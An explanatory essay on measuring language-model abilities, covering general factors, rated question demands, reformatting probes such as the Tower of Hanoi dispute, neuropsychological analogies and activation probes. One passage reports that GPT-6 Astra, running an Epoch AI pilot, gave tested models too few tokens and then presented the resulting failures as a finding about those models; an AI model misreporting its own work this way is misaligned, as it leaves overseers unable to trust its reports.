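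People who do well on one cognitive test tend to do well on others, and a single general factor typically accounts for 40 to 60 per cent of the variation in their scores. Language models show the same pattern, usually more strongly. David Ilić and Gilles Gignac reported it in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023), and Haznitrama and colleagues found it again in newer data. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, used fewer models and a closely related method that finds the combination of scores that varies most.

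| Analysis | Models | Tests | Variation due to the general factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 65.6% |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |

A general factor does not have to be the only one. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) attributes almost 70 per cent of the variation to a single factor but keeps two more. Ilić and Gignac found that one factor alone did not fit their data well, so they used a bifactor model, in which each score has a general and a specific source. *AI Cartography* (2026) describes a version with one specific factor for each benchmark. In simplified notation:

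score = (*a* × *g*) + (*b* × *s*) + error

Here *g* is the general factor, *s* is the specific factor, and *a* and *b* are the test's loadings on them. If the loadings are 0.8 and 0.4, the general factor accounts for 0.8², or 64 per cent, of the variation in the score, the specific factor for 16 per cent, and error for the remaining 20. The shares add up this way because the model assumes that *g* and *s* are uncorrelated, which *AI Cartography* considers unlikely for human abilities.

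Some of the general factor comes from the choice of models. Krakauer points out that early models are bad at everything and late models are good at everything, so mixing them makes any two tests correlate. Developers also train on much the same internet text and try to improve on well-known benchmarks. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the extracted factor is often little more than a measure of model size, which has no equivalent in human test-takers. Kearns took results from a public leaderboard and fitted a statistical model in which size affects capabilities and capabilities affect scores. It fitted better than ordinary factor analysis and removed the dominant factor that seemed to represent size.

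General factors can also arise without any general ability. The psychologist Godfrey Thomson argued in 1916 that each test might draw on many small, independent elements. Suppose there are 100 elements and each test uses a random 50. Any two tests will share about 25, which gives them a correlation of about 0.5. With eight such tests, a single factor would account for about 56 per cent of the variation, well within the range usually found in humans.

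Krakauer reports that the general factor has weakened as developers have produced models that specialise in reasoning. On four tests, it accounted for 92 per cent of the variation among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 64 per cent among models released from September 2024 onwards. Krakauer acknowledges that the later group, with four models, is too small to confirm a change. The decline could also be due to ceiling effects. As leading models approach full marks on an old test, their scores differ less, and the remaining differences may be mostly noise.

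### Rating what each question demands

In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) object that factors also depend heavily on which models and tests a researcher includes. They instead started from the questions. They wrote instructions for rating a question on 18 kinds of demand, from 0 (none) to 5 or more, and had a language model apply them to 16,108 questions from 63 tasks.

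Eleven of the scales cover general abilities, such as logical reasoning, and five cover areas of knowledge. One question might describe how Anne moves a marble while Sally is away and ask where Sally will look for it. That question could rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. Zhou and colleagues plotted how often each of 15 models succeeded at each level of demand and used the curves to estimate the model's abilities. If a model has levels 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four abilities and a question demands 0, 4, 1 and 0, they would predict failure because the model has level 2 on the second ability and the question demands level 4.

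The other two scales measure demands that make a question harder without testing more of the target ability. One is how unusual the question is, since a model may have memorised a common one. The other is volume. If a model gets 95 per cent of simple additions right, it will get ten out of ten right only about 60 per cent of the time, so a test that marks ten sums as a single question makes the model's arithmetic look much worse. Zhou and colleagues also rated separately how hard the answer was to guess, for example because there are few options.

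The ratings showed that many benchmarks are impure. These benchmarks often required abilities their designers had not meant to test, or included too few questions at some levels of the intended ability. The ratings also predicted success on individual questions better than two methods that did not use them, especially on new tasks and benchmarks. A model's size mostly determined its knowledge, while training to reason step by step improved logic and mathematics. This training also improved understanding of other minds, which was less expected.

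Good predictions are evidence that the scales capture something real about the questions. They don't establish that a model uses the abilities a question is rated for, since it might answer a question rated high for logic by recalling a similar one. The ratings are also useful regardless of how models reach their answers. *Scales++* (2025) uses ratings on 16 of the scales to choose a small set of questions to stand in for a larger benchmark.

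### Card sorting for language models

Haznitrama and colleagues adapted three of the original neuropsychological tests for language models in a benchmark called NeuroCognition, which has text and image versions. The first test is card sorting. The second is Raven's matrices, in which the model works out the missing item in a three-by-three pattern. The third is a spatial memory test, in which the model searches boxes for hidden tokens and has to avoid reopening boxes needlessly.

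The researchers gave the models a record of all their previous moves, so the models didn't have to remember them. Remembering moves is much of what makes the box test hard for people. Eleven people scored 0.90 out of 1 on it without a record and 0.98 with one. The adapted test therefore involves a different mixture of demands from the original, even though it has the same name.

Models' average scores on NeuroCognition had a correlation of 0.86 with their average scores on 11 ordinary benchmarks, but the sample was only ten models, so the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5 to 0.97. Scores on Raven's matrices with images had almost no correlation with the ordinary benchmarks (0.09). Across six models, they had a correlation of 0.87 with scores on ARC-AGI 2, another test of abstract visual patterns.

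The other two tests correlated less strongly with benchmarks meant to require the same abilities. Card sorting correlated at 0.24 with a test of switching between tasks, and the box test at 0.43 with a test of searching long texts. Neither correlation was statistically significant. Haznitrama and colleagues think the benchmarks make weaker demands on the shared abilities. The tests and benchmarks may also measure different things, but ten models are too few to tell.

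Reading images was a major source of difficulty. On one version of the box test, GPT-5 scored 0.63 with images alone and 0.99 when the researchers added text describing the same boxes. GPT-5 probably had trouble reading the images, because a model that could not keep track of the boxes should still have failed with the text. This explanation is simpler and fits GPT-5's result better than the researchers' conclusion that models struggle to manipulate information they already have.

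The researchers tried to separate such failures. When a model named a box that did not exist, they counted this as a failure to read the test. When it reopened an empty box, they counted this as a failure to keep track of the box. But a model may also reopen a box because it misread which one it had already opened, so the second kind of error can have more than one cause, as perseverative errors do in human patients.

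Task demands that are easy for people may be hard for models. People scored 81 per cent on Raven's matrices with images and only 43 to 44 per cent with text, although the two versions used different problems and different people. Models generally did better with text than with images. An image-based test that measures abstract reasoning fairly well in people may therefore mostly measure vision in a model.

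### Differences between models and parts inside a model

Factor analysis describes how models differ from each other, and a factor need not correspond to a component inside any one model. Suppose every model had completely separate components for mathematics and programming, and developers with larger budgets improved both. Models good at one would be good at the other, and factor analysis would find a single general factor. But disabling each component separately in any of these models would produce a double dissociation.

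Conversely, two abilities can share a component that factor analysis doesn't detect. Suppose every model used one component for both subjects, that component worked equally well in all of them, and the models differed only in how much they knew about each subject. Factor analysis could find two separate factors, because it detects only what varies between models, even though disabling the shared component would ruin both abilities. A strong general factor across models is therefore compatible with the domain-specific neurons that Han and colleagues found within them.

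Comparisons of current models run into the same limit. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, from a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into a single scale. In November 2026 two models roughly tied at the top of it, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. But when Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own staff's work, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent, 17 points less than Fable 5.2, as Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

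These results are not a crossover, because GPT-6.2 Astra does not clearly beat Fable 5.2 on either measure. A single shared resource could explain both results. Fable 5.2 might have slightly more of it, which might hardly affect the index but make a large difference to staff tasks. The tie on the index may also hide differences, since models with different strengths can get the same total.

The staff tasks are themselves very impure. An earlier round in October used 11 tasks, ranging from graphic design to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). A model's score is the share of Epoch AI's requirements for its employees that it meets. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment in which GPT-6 Astra allowed the tested models too few tokens, so 22 per cent of runs produced no answer. GPT-6 Astra then reported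 these failures as a finding about the models. It may have planned badly, not known how many tokens the models needed, or failed to question a strange result, and the score does not distinguish between these causes.

Two slightly older models come closer to a crossover. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored a record 170 on Epoch AI's mathematics index, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1, but scored 164 on its software engineering index, where Fable 5.1 scored 167. If both differences exceed the uncertainty in the scores, they form a crossover, which rules out a single shared resource as long as the other assumptions of the crossover proof hold.

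Even a reliable crossover here would not show that either model has separate parts for mathematics and programming. The two companies may have trained their models on different material, and in McClelland and Lupyan's networks, differences in training produced opposite strengths without separate components. To test for separate parts, researchers would have to disable components within one model and test it on both subjects. Only the developers can currently do this, because neither company has released the weights.

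## Reformatting probes: the same problem in another form

Researchers can change the form of a test without access to a model's weights, so they can use this method even on models that only the developers can ablate. The method also works on people. In 1988, the patient DF nearly died of carbon monoxide poisoning. Afterwards she could still see colours and textures, but she could no longer recognise objects, or even simple geometric figures, by their shape.

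### DF and the slot

*How do the two visual streams interact with each other?* (Milner, 2017) describes the best-known test of DF's vision. She faced an upright disc with a large slot, which the researchers set at different angles. Her reports of the angle bore little or no relation to the real one. But she had no difficulty when asked to put her hand or a card through the slot, as if posting a letter, and her hand began to turn the right way as soon as it moved. Goodale, Milner and colleagues confirmed the result in 1991 using the same card for both tasks. DF could not turn the card to match the slot while keeping her arm still, but she posted it accurately. Neither task required her to speak, so a problem with describing what she saw cannot explain the difference.

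Goodale and Milner proposed in 1992 that the brain processes vision along two pathways. The ventral stream, which runs to the lower temporal lobe, produces what we consciously see. The dorsal stream, which runs to the parietal lobe, guides movement. On this theory, DF had lost a crucial part of the ventral stream and kept most of the dorsal stream. Other patients, such as RV, had the reverse impairment, which completed the double dissociation.

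Later work has qualified this account. *Pointing in Visual Periphery* notes that DF's cortex is also unusually thin in part of the dorsal stream. Marc Himmelbach and colleagues compared her earlier results with those of 20 new healthy volunteers and found that her posting was slightly but significantly worse. Both of her abilities therefore seem to be impaired, but the gap between them is still far larger than in healthy people.

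Thomas Schenk raised a more serious objection. He used a mirror to show DF an object that was actually somewhere else, so her fingers closed on empty air. Under these conditions, she stopped adjusting her grip to the object's width. Schenk concluded that she normally makes up for her poor sight by touching the object at the end of each grasp. Whitwell, Milner and Goodale (2014), in *The Two Visual Systems Hypothesis*, reply that reaching for an object one cannot touch is a kind of mime, which depends on conscious perception. Healthy people also moved differently in this task, opening their hands much as they do when asked to show an object's width. Two of these three authors devised the theory they defend, but their reply fits an earlier finding. When researchers took an object away and asked DF to show how she would have picked it up, her grip no longer varied with its width after two seconds,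 while healthy people's still did after 30.

In another version of the task, DF could post a T-shaped object through a T-shaped hole only about half the time, and in nearly all her errors the object was about 90 degrees off. Milner thinks DF can use the angle of one edge but cannot combine two edges into a shape. Her success with the card therefore shows that her brain registers the slot's angle and can use it immediately to guide her hand, but not that she has an intact sense of shape that she merely fails to report.

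### Why one success can outweigh several failures

A reformatting probe is a test that keeps the underlying problem fixed and changes how it is presented or answered. If a model succeeds in one fair format, it has the capability. Even a model that fails in several formats may have it, because each format makes other demands that the model may have failed to meet. Failures in many formats with different extra demands make it more likely that the capability is missing, but the model could still succeed in another format.

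But the success must be too consistent to be luck. Someone guessing among four options has a 97 per cent chance of being right at least once in twelve independent attempts. A researcher who tries twelve formats and reports the best one must therefore test that format again on new questions.

A format is unfair if it gives away part of the answer. A model that cannot multiply 17 by 24 may still choose 408 from a list whose other options are 9 and 12,000. A new format may also replace the task with an easier one. Asking only for the last digit of the product reduces the problem to 7 times 4.

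The new version may also match text the model has memorised, which can cause failures as well as false successes. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) took a familiar kind of puzzle, in which four people with supplies must cross a river in a boat that carries only 100 kg, and raised the limit to 300 kg. Claude 3.5 correctly worked out that the whole party weighed 290 kg, but then wrote that they could not all go at once and described five crossings. It probably followed the usual form of answer to such puzzles. On the original puzzle, the same habit could have produced a correct answer without the reasoning the puzzle was meant to test.

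Finally, a new format can change whether a correct answer gets credit. If the answer key lists "41" and the grading program accepts only exact matches, a model that writes "forty-one" gets no credit. Its score will rise when the researcher asks for digits, even though its arithmetic is the same.

### A control for addition in words

Suppose a model adds numbers correctly 95 per cent of the time when they are in digits, but only 60 per cent of the time when both the numbers and the answer are in words. It might have learned to add only in digits, or it might have trouble reading and writing long number words. To find out, a researcher can ask it to copy numbers written in words. Suppose it copies them correctly 63 per cent of the time.

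If copying makes the same demands on reading and writing as the addition problem, the model needs to both copy and add correctly. If the two steps are independent, it should succeed at both about 60 per cent of the time (0.95 × 0.63). This matches its score, so the format accounts for the whole drop.

Assuming independence makes little difference in this example. The model would get 58 per cent right if it never failed at copying and adding on the same problem, and 63 per cent if it failed at adding only on problems where it also failed at copying. The assumption matters more when both rates are well below 100 per cent.

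The match could still be a coincidence, because a model might copy badly for one reason and add badly for another. If its copying errors recur on the same numbers, the researcher can check individual problems. If copying errors explain the drop, the model should add correctly about 95 per cent of the time when it can copy the numbers and nearly always fail when it cannot. If the model could copy 90 per cent of the numbers, copying errors would lower its score only to about 86 per cent, and the other 26 points of the drop would need another explanation.

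### How much prompt sensitivity came from rigid scoring

In 2023 and 2024, several groups, including Melanie Sclar and colleagues, reported that small changes to a prompt could greatly change a model's score. On one set of school science questions, replacing the letters that labelled the options with numbers completely reversed the ranking of four models.

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, asked how much of this sensitivity came from the scoring. They gave seven models questions from six benchmarks, each with 12 differently worded prompts. They scored the answers by the usual rigid methods and also by asking another language model whether each answer meant the same as the correct one. For multiple-choice questions, the rigid method took the option the model gave the highest probability, without having the model write an answer.

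On the school science questions, Gemma 2 scored from 25 to 90 per cent with rigid scoring, depending on the prompt. The standard deviation across prompts fell from 28 percentage points to 0.5 when a language model judged the written answers instead. The ranking of four openly available models also became much more stable, with the average correlation between rankings under different prompts rising from 0.30 to 0.92, where 1 would mean that the order never changed.

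Part of this improvement may have come from letting the models write their answers, because Hua and colleagues changed that along with the scoring. The mathematics results better isolate the effect of scoring. There, the rigid method was a program that recognised equivalent expressions. Its rankings were nearly as stable as the judge's (0.959 versus 0.965), so a good set of rules can work about as well as a judge.

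However, a stable average score can hide answers that change with the prompt. Hua and colleagues also had people mark the answers to 300 questions under all 12 prompts. For 27 per cent of the questions, at least one prompt led to a right answer and at least one to a wrong one. On a set of very difficult science questions, the figure was 48 per cent. Gains on some questions cancelled losses on others, so the average hardly moved. Random sampling cannot explain the changes, because the models always chose their most probable next token. Rigid scoring had greatly exaggerated the effect of prompts on the overall score, but the wording still affected many individual answers.

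Using a language model as the judge can reintroduce the same problem. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports that judges' scores shift with minor changes to the judges' instructions, such as reordering the marking criteria. Hua and colleagues obtained almost the same scores with a different judge, but this tests the choice of judge rather than the wording of its instructions. *JudgeSense* (2026) warns that a judge can agree well with people on average and still change its verdict on particular items when someone rewords the question.

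*JudgeSense* also points out that a judge may give different verdicts on the same prompt. The same is true of any model that chooses its words partly at random. Researchers therefore need to measure how often answers change when the wording stays the same. If a model changes its answer to 20 per cent of questions when asked again in the same words, and to 22 per cent when asked in different words, the wording has made little difference. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) includes this comparison by measuring stability separately across repeats of one prompt and across versions with irrelevant details changed.

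### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

In June 2025, researchers at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), which many people read as proof that language models cannot really reason. The researchers tested reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before they answer, on puzzles that could be made gradually harder. They scored an answer as correct only if every move was legal and the last one solved the puzzle.

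One puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi, which has three pegs and a stack of disks with the largest at the bottom. The player must move the whole stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. A puzzle with *n* disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten. In another puzzle, River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too.

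Every model's accuracy fell to near zero once a puzzle was large enough. For the Tower of Hanoi, this began at seven or eight disks. As the puzzles approached this size, the models also started to write less working. Giving them the solution method did not help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models could not develop reasoning that generalised beyond a certain complexity.

The best-known reply was *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), which the AI model Claude Opus largely wrote. According to the technology news site The Decoder, Lawsen later said the paper was a joke and full of errors. Its main objections are still worth checking, because they could be right whatever Lawsen intended.

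One clearly correct objection is that the original River Crossing test included impossible puzzles. *River Crossing Problems* (2018) proves that those with six or more pairs and a boat for three people have no solution, so failing them is not evidence about the models' reasoning. Shojaee and colleagues later dropped these puzzles but pointed out that most models had already failed with three pairs, a puzzle that needs only 11 moves.

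Lawsen also argued that the models ran out of tokens before they could finish their answers. At about ten tokens per move, a solution takes some 41,000 tokens for 12 disks and 82,000 for 13, while the limit was 64,000. The objection therefore holds for puzzles with 13 disks or more, and Shojaee and colleagues also removed those. It cannot explain failures with eight disks, where the solution takes fewer than 3,000 tokens. Lawsen conceded that the collapse came well before the limit and suggested that the models had chosen to stop early. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) repeated the Hanoi test with a limit of 30,000 tokens. No answer was cut off, so the limit was not the main cause of failure there either.

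When Lawrence Chan reproduced part of the experiment for *Beware general claims about generalizable reasoning*, he found better evidence that models stop early. With nine or more disks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote that the puzzle would take too many tokens to solve by hand. It gave the correct general method, then a wrong list of moves that it had not worked out. This would explain why models wrote out less reasoning on larger puzzles, but not why they failed with seven or eight disks.

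Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tried to remove the problem of length by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time. They also had two copies of the model take turns. Together with the earlier tests, this gives five formats for the Tower of Hanoi:

| What the model had to do | Result |
|---|---|
| List all the moves | Collapse from seven or eight disks |
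| List all the moves after being told the method | No clear improvement |
| Give a few moves at a time | Failures from around eight disks |
| Take turns with another copy of the model | Trouble from four disks |
| Write a program that prints the moves | Very high accuracy with 15 disks, in a few trials |

The last result, Lawsen's, shows that the models could state a correct general solution, but they may have remembered the program, since programming textbooks often use this puzzle as an exercise. Stating a solution is also a different task from the original one of carrying it out, just as a person can know how to do long division and still make mistakes in doing it. A better test of whether a model can devise a solution would change a rule so that the textbook program no longer works, for example by forbidding moves directly between the first and third pegs.

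The number of moves does not fully explain the failures with eight disks either. A model that solves the five-disk puzzle 98 per cent of the time should solve the eight-disk puzzle about 85 per cent of the time, if its chance of making a mistake is the same on every move in both puzzles. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect with five disks, but with eight disks the models' first mistake typically came at around move 40 of 255. Mistakes therefore became more frequent as the puzzle grew, even early in the solution. The models of early 2025 did have difficulty carrying out this procedure by hand, but this does not show that they could not reason.

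River Crossing shows that success can mislead too. Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably solved the puzzle with 100 pairs and a boat for four people, which Dellibarda Varela and colleagues present as a striking contrast with the Apple results. But a boat for four makes the puzzle easy. Two pairs cross, one pair brings the boat back and collects the next pair, and so on until everyone is across. Nobody is separated from their agent, so solving it for 100 pairs just means repeating one step many times. Gemini did much worse with four or five pairs and a boat for three, because no such simple pattern works.

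Gemini had little trouble with three pairs and a two-person boat, a case that most of the Apple team's models had failed. So not all reasoning models fail on it, although Gemini may have memorised the solution. Chan found that Claude models did much better on this puzzle when he used its traditional characters, such as missionaries and cannibals, instead of actors and agents. Sometimes they gave the right answer even though their written working had not reached it. They had probably memorised the solution to the familiar version, so their success on it was not evidence that they could work it out.

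### Humanity's First Exam

Models have since improved enough to produce formally verified results in research mathematics, but they still make mistakes on tasks that people find easy. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 such tasks, some in text and some with pictures. One task is to count the mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. Another is to name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

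*Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) describes an exam whose tasks come in families of four, each with an original question and three variants that differ in wording, objects or layout. This makes the exam a large set of reformatting probes, although changing the objects or layout can also change the problem slightly.

The five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent of the questions correctly on a single try. When one success per family of close variants was enough, they scored 100 per cent. When they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and variants, they averaged 86 per cent, ranging from 80.5 to 92.4. The weakest of the 18 models scored 80 points lower on consistency than in the best case.

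Much of the drop among the best models comes from requiring several correct answers at once. Four independent answers, each with a 97 per cent chance of being right, would all be right only 89 per cent of the time. The exam also overstates how often models fail on easy tasks in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five earlier models got it wrong in four tries.

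A model can have a capability and still answer inconsistently. A person who can add will occasionally make a mistake, and a model that usually counts the mugs correctly can count mugs, provided it does better than chance. But inconsistency does show that the model is unreliable, which may matter more to someone who wants to use it without checking every answer.

The pattern of mistakes can also show that a capability is narrower than its name suggests. Suppose two models each answer four versions of a counting question four times, and both are right 12 times out of 16. The first gets each version right three times out of four, so it can count in every version but makes occasional mistakes. The second always gets three versions right and always fails the fourth, in which some of the objects overlap, so it may be able to count only clearly separated objects.

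Errors in visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers on the exam, and extra reasoning helped much less with these questions than with text questions. To check whether a model fails at seeing or at counting, a researcher could replace the picture of the mugs with a written list that says whether each mug is at the front and steaming. The researcher must not number the mugs, because that would give away part of the answer.

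## Knowledge found inside a model and missing from its answers

Rewording a question still tests a model through its answers, but researchers can also look for the knowledge without relying on them. Psychologists do this with patients whose behaviour shows more than they can report, as when DF's hand turned to match a slot whose angle she could not judge.

### Blindsight and covert face recognition

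Damage to the visual cortex at the back of the brain can make a person blind in part of the visual field. Some people with such damage can still point to a light in the blind area, or guess the tilt of a line there, far more accurately than chance, even though they insist they see nothing. Lawrence Weiskrantz and his colleagues named this blindsight in the 1970s.

People with prosopagnosia cannot recognise faces, in severe cases not even those of their families. *Understanding covert recognition*, by Burton, Young and colleagues, reports that PH, a patient with this disorder, performed normally on indirect tests. In one such test, seeing a face speeds up a person's response to the name of someone related. The most common test, according to *Savings in Relearning Face—Name Associations as Evidence for “Covert Recognition” in Prosopagnosia*, is to teach patients names for faces they used to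 know. Some learn the correct names more easily than incorrect ones.

Farah, O'Reilly and Vecera (1993), in *Dissociated overt and covert recognition as an emergent property*, proposed that these patients' face recognition system is damaged but not destroyed, rather than intact but cut off from conscious access. They built a simple network that linked faces to names and to facts about people, then damaged the part that processed faces. The network could no longer identify the faces, but it still showed covert recognition in three different tests, even though it had no intact store of faces. In one test, it relearned correct names faster than it learned incorrect ones.

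Suppose the network names a face when the signal for a name reaches 10, and damage has reduced the signal for the correct name from 14 to 6, so the network can no longer name the face. If each round of practice adds 1, the network relearns the correct name in four rounds but needs ten to learn an incorrect name whose signal starts at zero. Relearning is a more sensitive measure than naming because it can detect a signal too weak to produce a name.

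A single weakened signal can therefore explain why a patient fails a direct test but passes an indirect one. It could not explain the two measures changing in opposite directions, as Schmidt and Biafora describe in experiments with healthy people. In some conditions, a briefly flashed shape affected people's response times more even as they became worse at identifying it. The two tests must also concern the same feature. If a hidden shape affects responses because it is a square, the direct test should measure whether people can identify its shape, not whether they can tell that something appeared.

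Burton and colleagues explained PH's results with a different model, in which the stored faces survive but their connections to knowledge about people are weak. A face seems familiar only if enough activity gets through, but a smaller amount can still affect responses to related names. Covert recognition alone is not enough to choose between this model and Farah's, since in both it results from weak activity in a damaged system.

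If patients fail direct tests only because those tests are less sensitive, longer tests should reveal some recognition. Stone and Valentine (2003), in *Viewpoint*, collected results from ten people with severe prosopagnosia who had tried to pick the familiar face from each of a series of pairs. Nine scored above the 50 per cent expected from guessing, and the average was 55.5 per cent. The individual tests were often too short to detect such a small effect. One patient saw only 16 pairs. On a test of that length, someone whose true accuracy is 60 per cent would get a significant result only about one time in six.

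The pooled evidence is weak too. The average was significant only in a one-sided test, and it falls to 53.3 per cent without one patient who scored 75 per cent. If the effect is real, both models need changes. In Burton's model, activity below the threshold cannot affect a choice between two faces. Farah's network could in principle detect familiar faces because it processes them faster, but this speed advantage had largely disappeared at levels of damage where other covert effects remained.

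Some patients can also briefly regain conscious recognition. *Provoked overt recognition in acquired prosopagnosia* (Pitcher, Caulfield and Burton, 2023) describes how patients sometimes recognise faces when they see several people from the same category together, such as actors. This is easier to explain if the signal is normally too weak for conscious recognition than if the store of face knowledge is completely cut off.

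### How an activation probe works

An activation probe is the nearest equivalent of an indirect test for a language model. To train one, a researcher might run 2,000 true and false statements through a model and record the activations in one layer at the last token of each. The most common kind, a linear probe, multiplies each activation by a weight and adds the results and a constant to get a total, *s*. It then converts *s* into the probability that the statement is true:

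*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*s*))

Suppose there are two activations, 0.5 and −1.2, the weights are 2 and −1, and the constant is −1. The total is 1 + 1.2 − 1 = 1.2, so the probability is 0.77. Training changes the probe's weights and constant, not the model. If the trained probe classifies 90 per cent of new statements correctly, the activations contain information that correlates with truth, but this does not yet show that the model knows which statements are true.

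### Whether the probe has learned the task itself

A probe learns from labelled examples, so it may pick up an ability that the model lacks. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested for this by training probes to identify each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they randomly gave each word one of 45 labels and kept it fixed, so "dog" might always have label 17. Nothing about the language could help with this task, so the probe had to memorise the labels. They defined selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the part-of-speech task minus its accuracy on the control task.

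| Probe | Parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| With 1,000 intermediate units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| With 10 intermediate units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes identified parts of speech almost equally well, but the largest could memorise nearly any set of labels, so its high score is weaker evidence about ELMo. But selectivity is an imperfect guide. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that a new kind of probe scored 74 per cent on random labels, which made it look unselective even though other tests suggested the opposite. A probe can memorise a label for each word only if the activations identify the word, so its score on random labels depends partly on the model.

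The control also has to test for the shortcut a researcher suspects. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning would help it answer directly when copied into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning helped more often, so a probe might have succeeded by detecting position alone. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among activations from the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat their controls, by an average of 0.28 in one model and 0.26 in another, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

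Probes that predict whether a model will answer correctly could also succeed just by detecting easy questions. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) tested this by predicting one model's success from another model's activations. For most of the models they tested, this worked about as well as using the model's own activations. Models often succeed and fail on the same questions, so the researchers also looked only at questions that one model answered correctly and another didn't. On these, a model's own activations gave an advantage of about 5 per cent for factual questions, but none for mathematics. Some information about factual success seems to be specific to each model, but much less than a probe's overall accuracy would suggest.

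Even information specific to a model may not indicate whether its answers are true. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) found that activations mainly reflect whether a model is relying on associations it learned in training. False answers that come from strong associations produce activations much like those of correct answers.

### Whether the model uses the information

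Information can also be present in a model without affecting its answers. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) examined small models that process nested brackets. Probes could decode the depth of nesting, a distance, and the type of the last bracket still open. Removing the directions for depth and distance had almost no effect on performance, but blocking the attention that carried the bracket type made the models fail. The comparison is slightly uneven because the two interventions are different.

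Probes can also miss information that a model uses. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image models that count objects. In the middle layers, the model's answer changed when researchers copied activity from the parts of an image that showed objects, even though probes found little information about the count in those parts. In the final layer, probes could read the count from those parts, but copying their activity no longer changed the answer.

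Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, applied this kind of test to a probe for truth in Gemma 2 9B, which was told to answer incorrectly when judging statements. They broke the activity of one layer into 16,384 features, each a pattern that is active on only some texts. They ranked the features twice, by how closely they matched the probe and by how strongly they affected the model's choice between "true" and "false". Only about 12 per cent of the top features were the same in both rankings.

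Removing 16 features that were on both lists changed 13 per cent of the model's answers, and removing 54 changed 27 per cent. Removing an equal number of features that mattered only to the probe changed about 6 per cent, and removing random features changed 1 per cent. The difference was smaller on statements that were not used to choose the features, where removing shared features changed 12.2 per cent of answers and removing probe-only features changed 8.5 per cent.

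Even the features on both lists mainly made the model more inclined to answer "true", rather than acting as a store of correct answers. When Tiwari and colleagues removed 16 of them, 86 of the 90 answers that changed went from "true" to "false", and the model did not become more accurate.

### Grammar and meaning

*Large Language Models as Neurolinguistic Subjects* (He, Nie and colleagues, 2025) compared what probes could read inside models with what the models could do when asked. The study tested six models with 7 or 8 billion weights on minimal pairs in English, Chinese and German. Some pairs tested linguistic form, such as "Mice are hurting a waiter" and "Mice was hurting a waiter". Others tested meaning, such as whether a helmet or a cap can absorb shocks.

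He and colleagues asked each model directly, compared the probabilities it gave to the two sentences, and trained a linear probe to tell good sentences from bad ones. Probes gave the highest scores and direct questions the lowest. For syntax, the average was 97 per cent with probes and 56.1 per cent with direct questions, where guessing would give 50. All three methods gave better results for form than for meaning.

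He and colleagues also trained the probe on random numbers in place of activations to check what it could learn by itself. If it still did well, they reduced its score on the activations. For example, a probe that scored 0.90 on activations and 0.55 on random numbers would get a corrected score of 0.81. This guards against a probe scoring well by memorising sentences. But random numbers contain no information about the words, so the control cannot show whether the probe relied on some clue in the wording other than grammar or meaning.

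He and colleagues treat the probe as a measure of the models' true competence, but the comparison favours the probe. It was trained on thousands of labelled examples, while the direct questions made the kind of extra demands that Hu and Frank examined. Training models to follow instructions raised their scores on direct questions about form but hardly changed the probe's results, as expected if those demands had caused much of the difficulty. The study also did not test whether models use the information the probe detects. The probe's greater sensitivity as a test is therefore enough to explain the gap between its results and the models' answers.

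*Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) used a test of social bias in which the correct answer to about half the questions is "undetermined". Llama 3.1 8B chose this option 13 to 27 per cent of the time and got 60 to 68 per cent of questions right. Probes chose it 38 to 51 per cent of the time and got 78 to 89 per cent right. Probes can learn from their training examples how often "undetermined" is correct, so the accuracy gap may partly reflect their greater tendency to choose it. The gap was comparatively small on tests of factual knowledge.

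### Facts a model ranks first but never states

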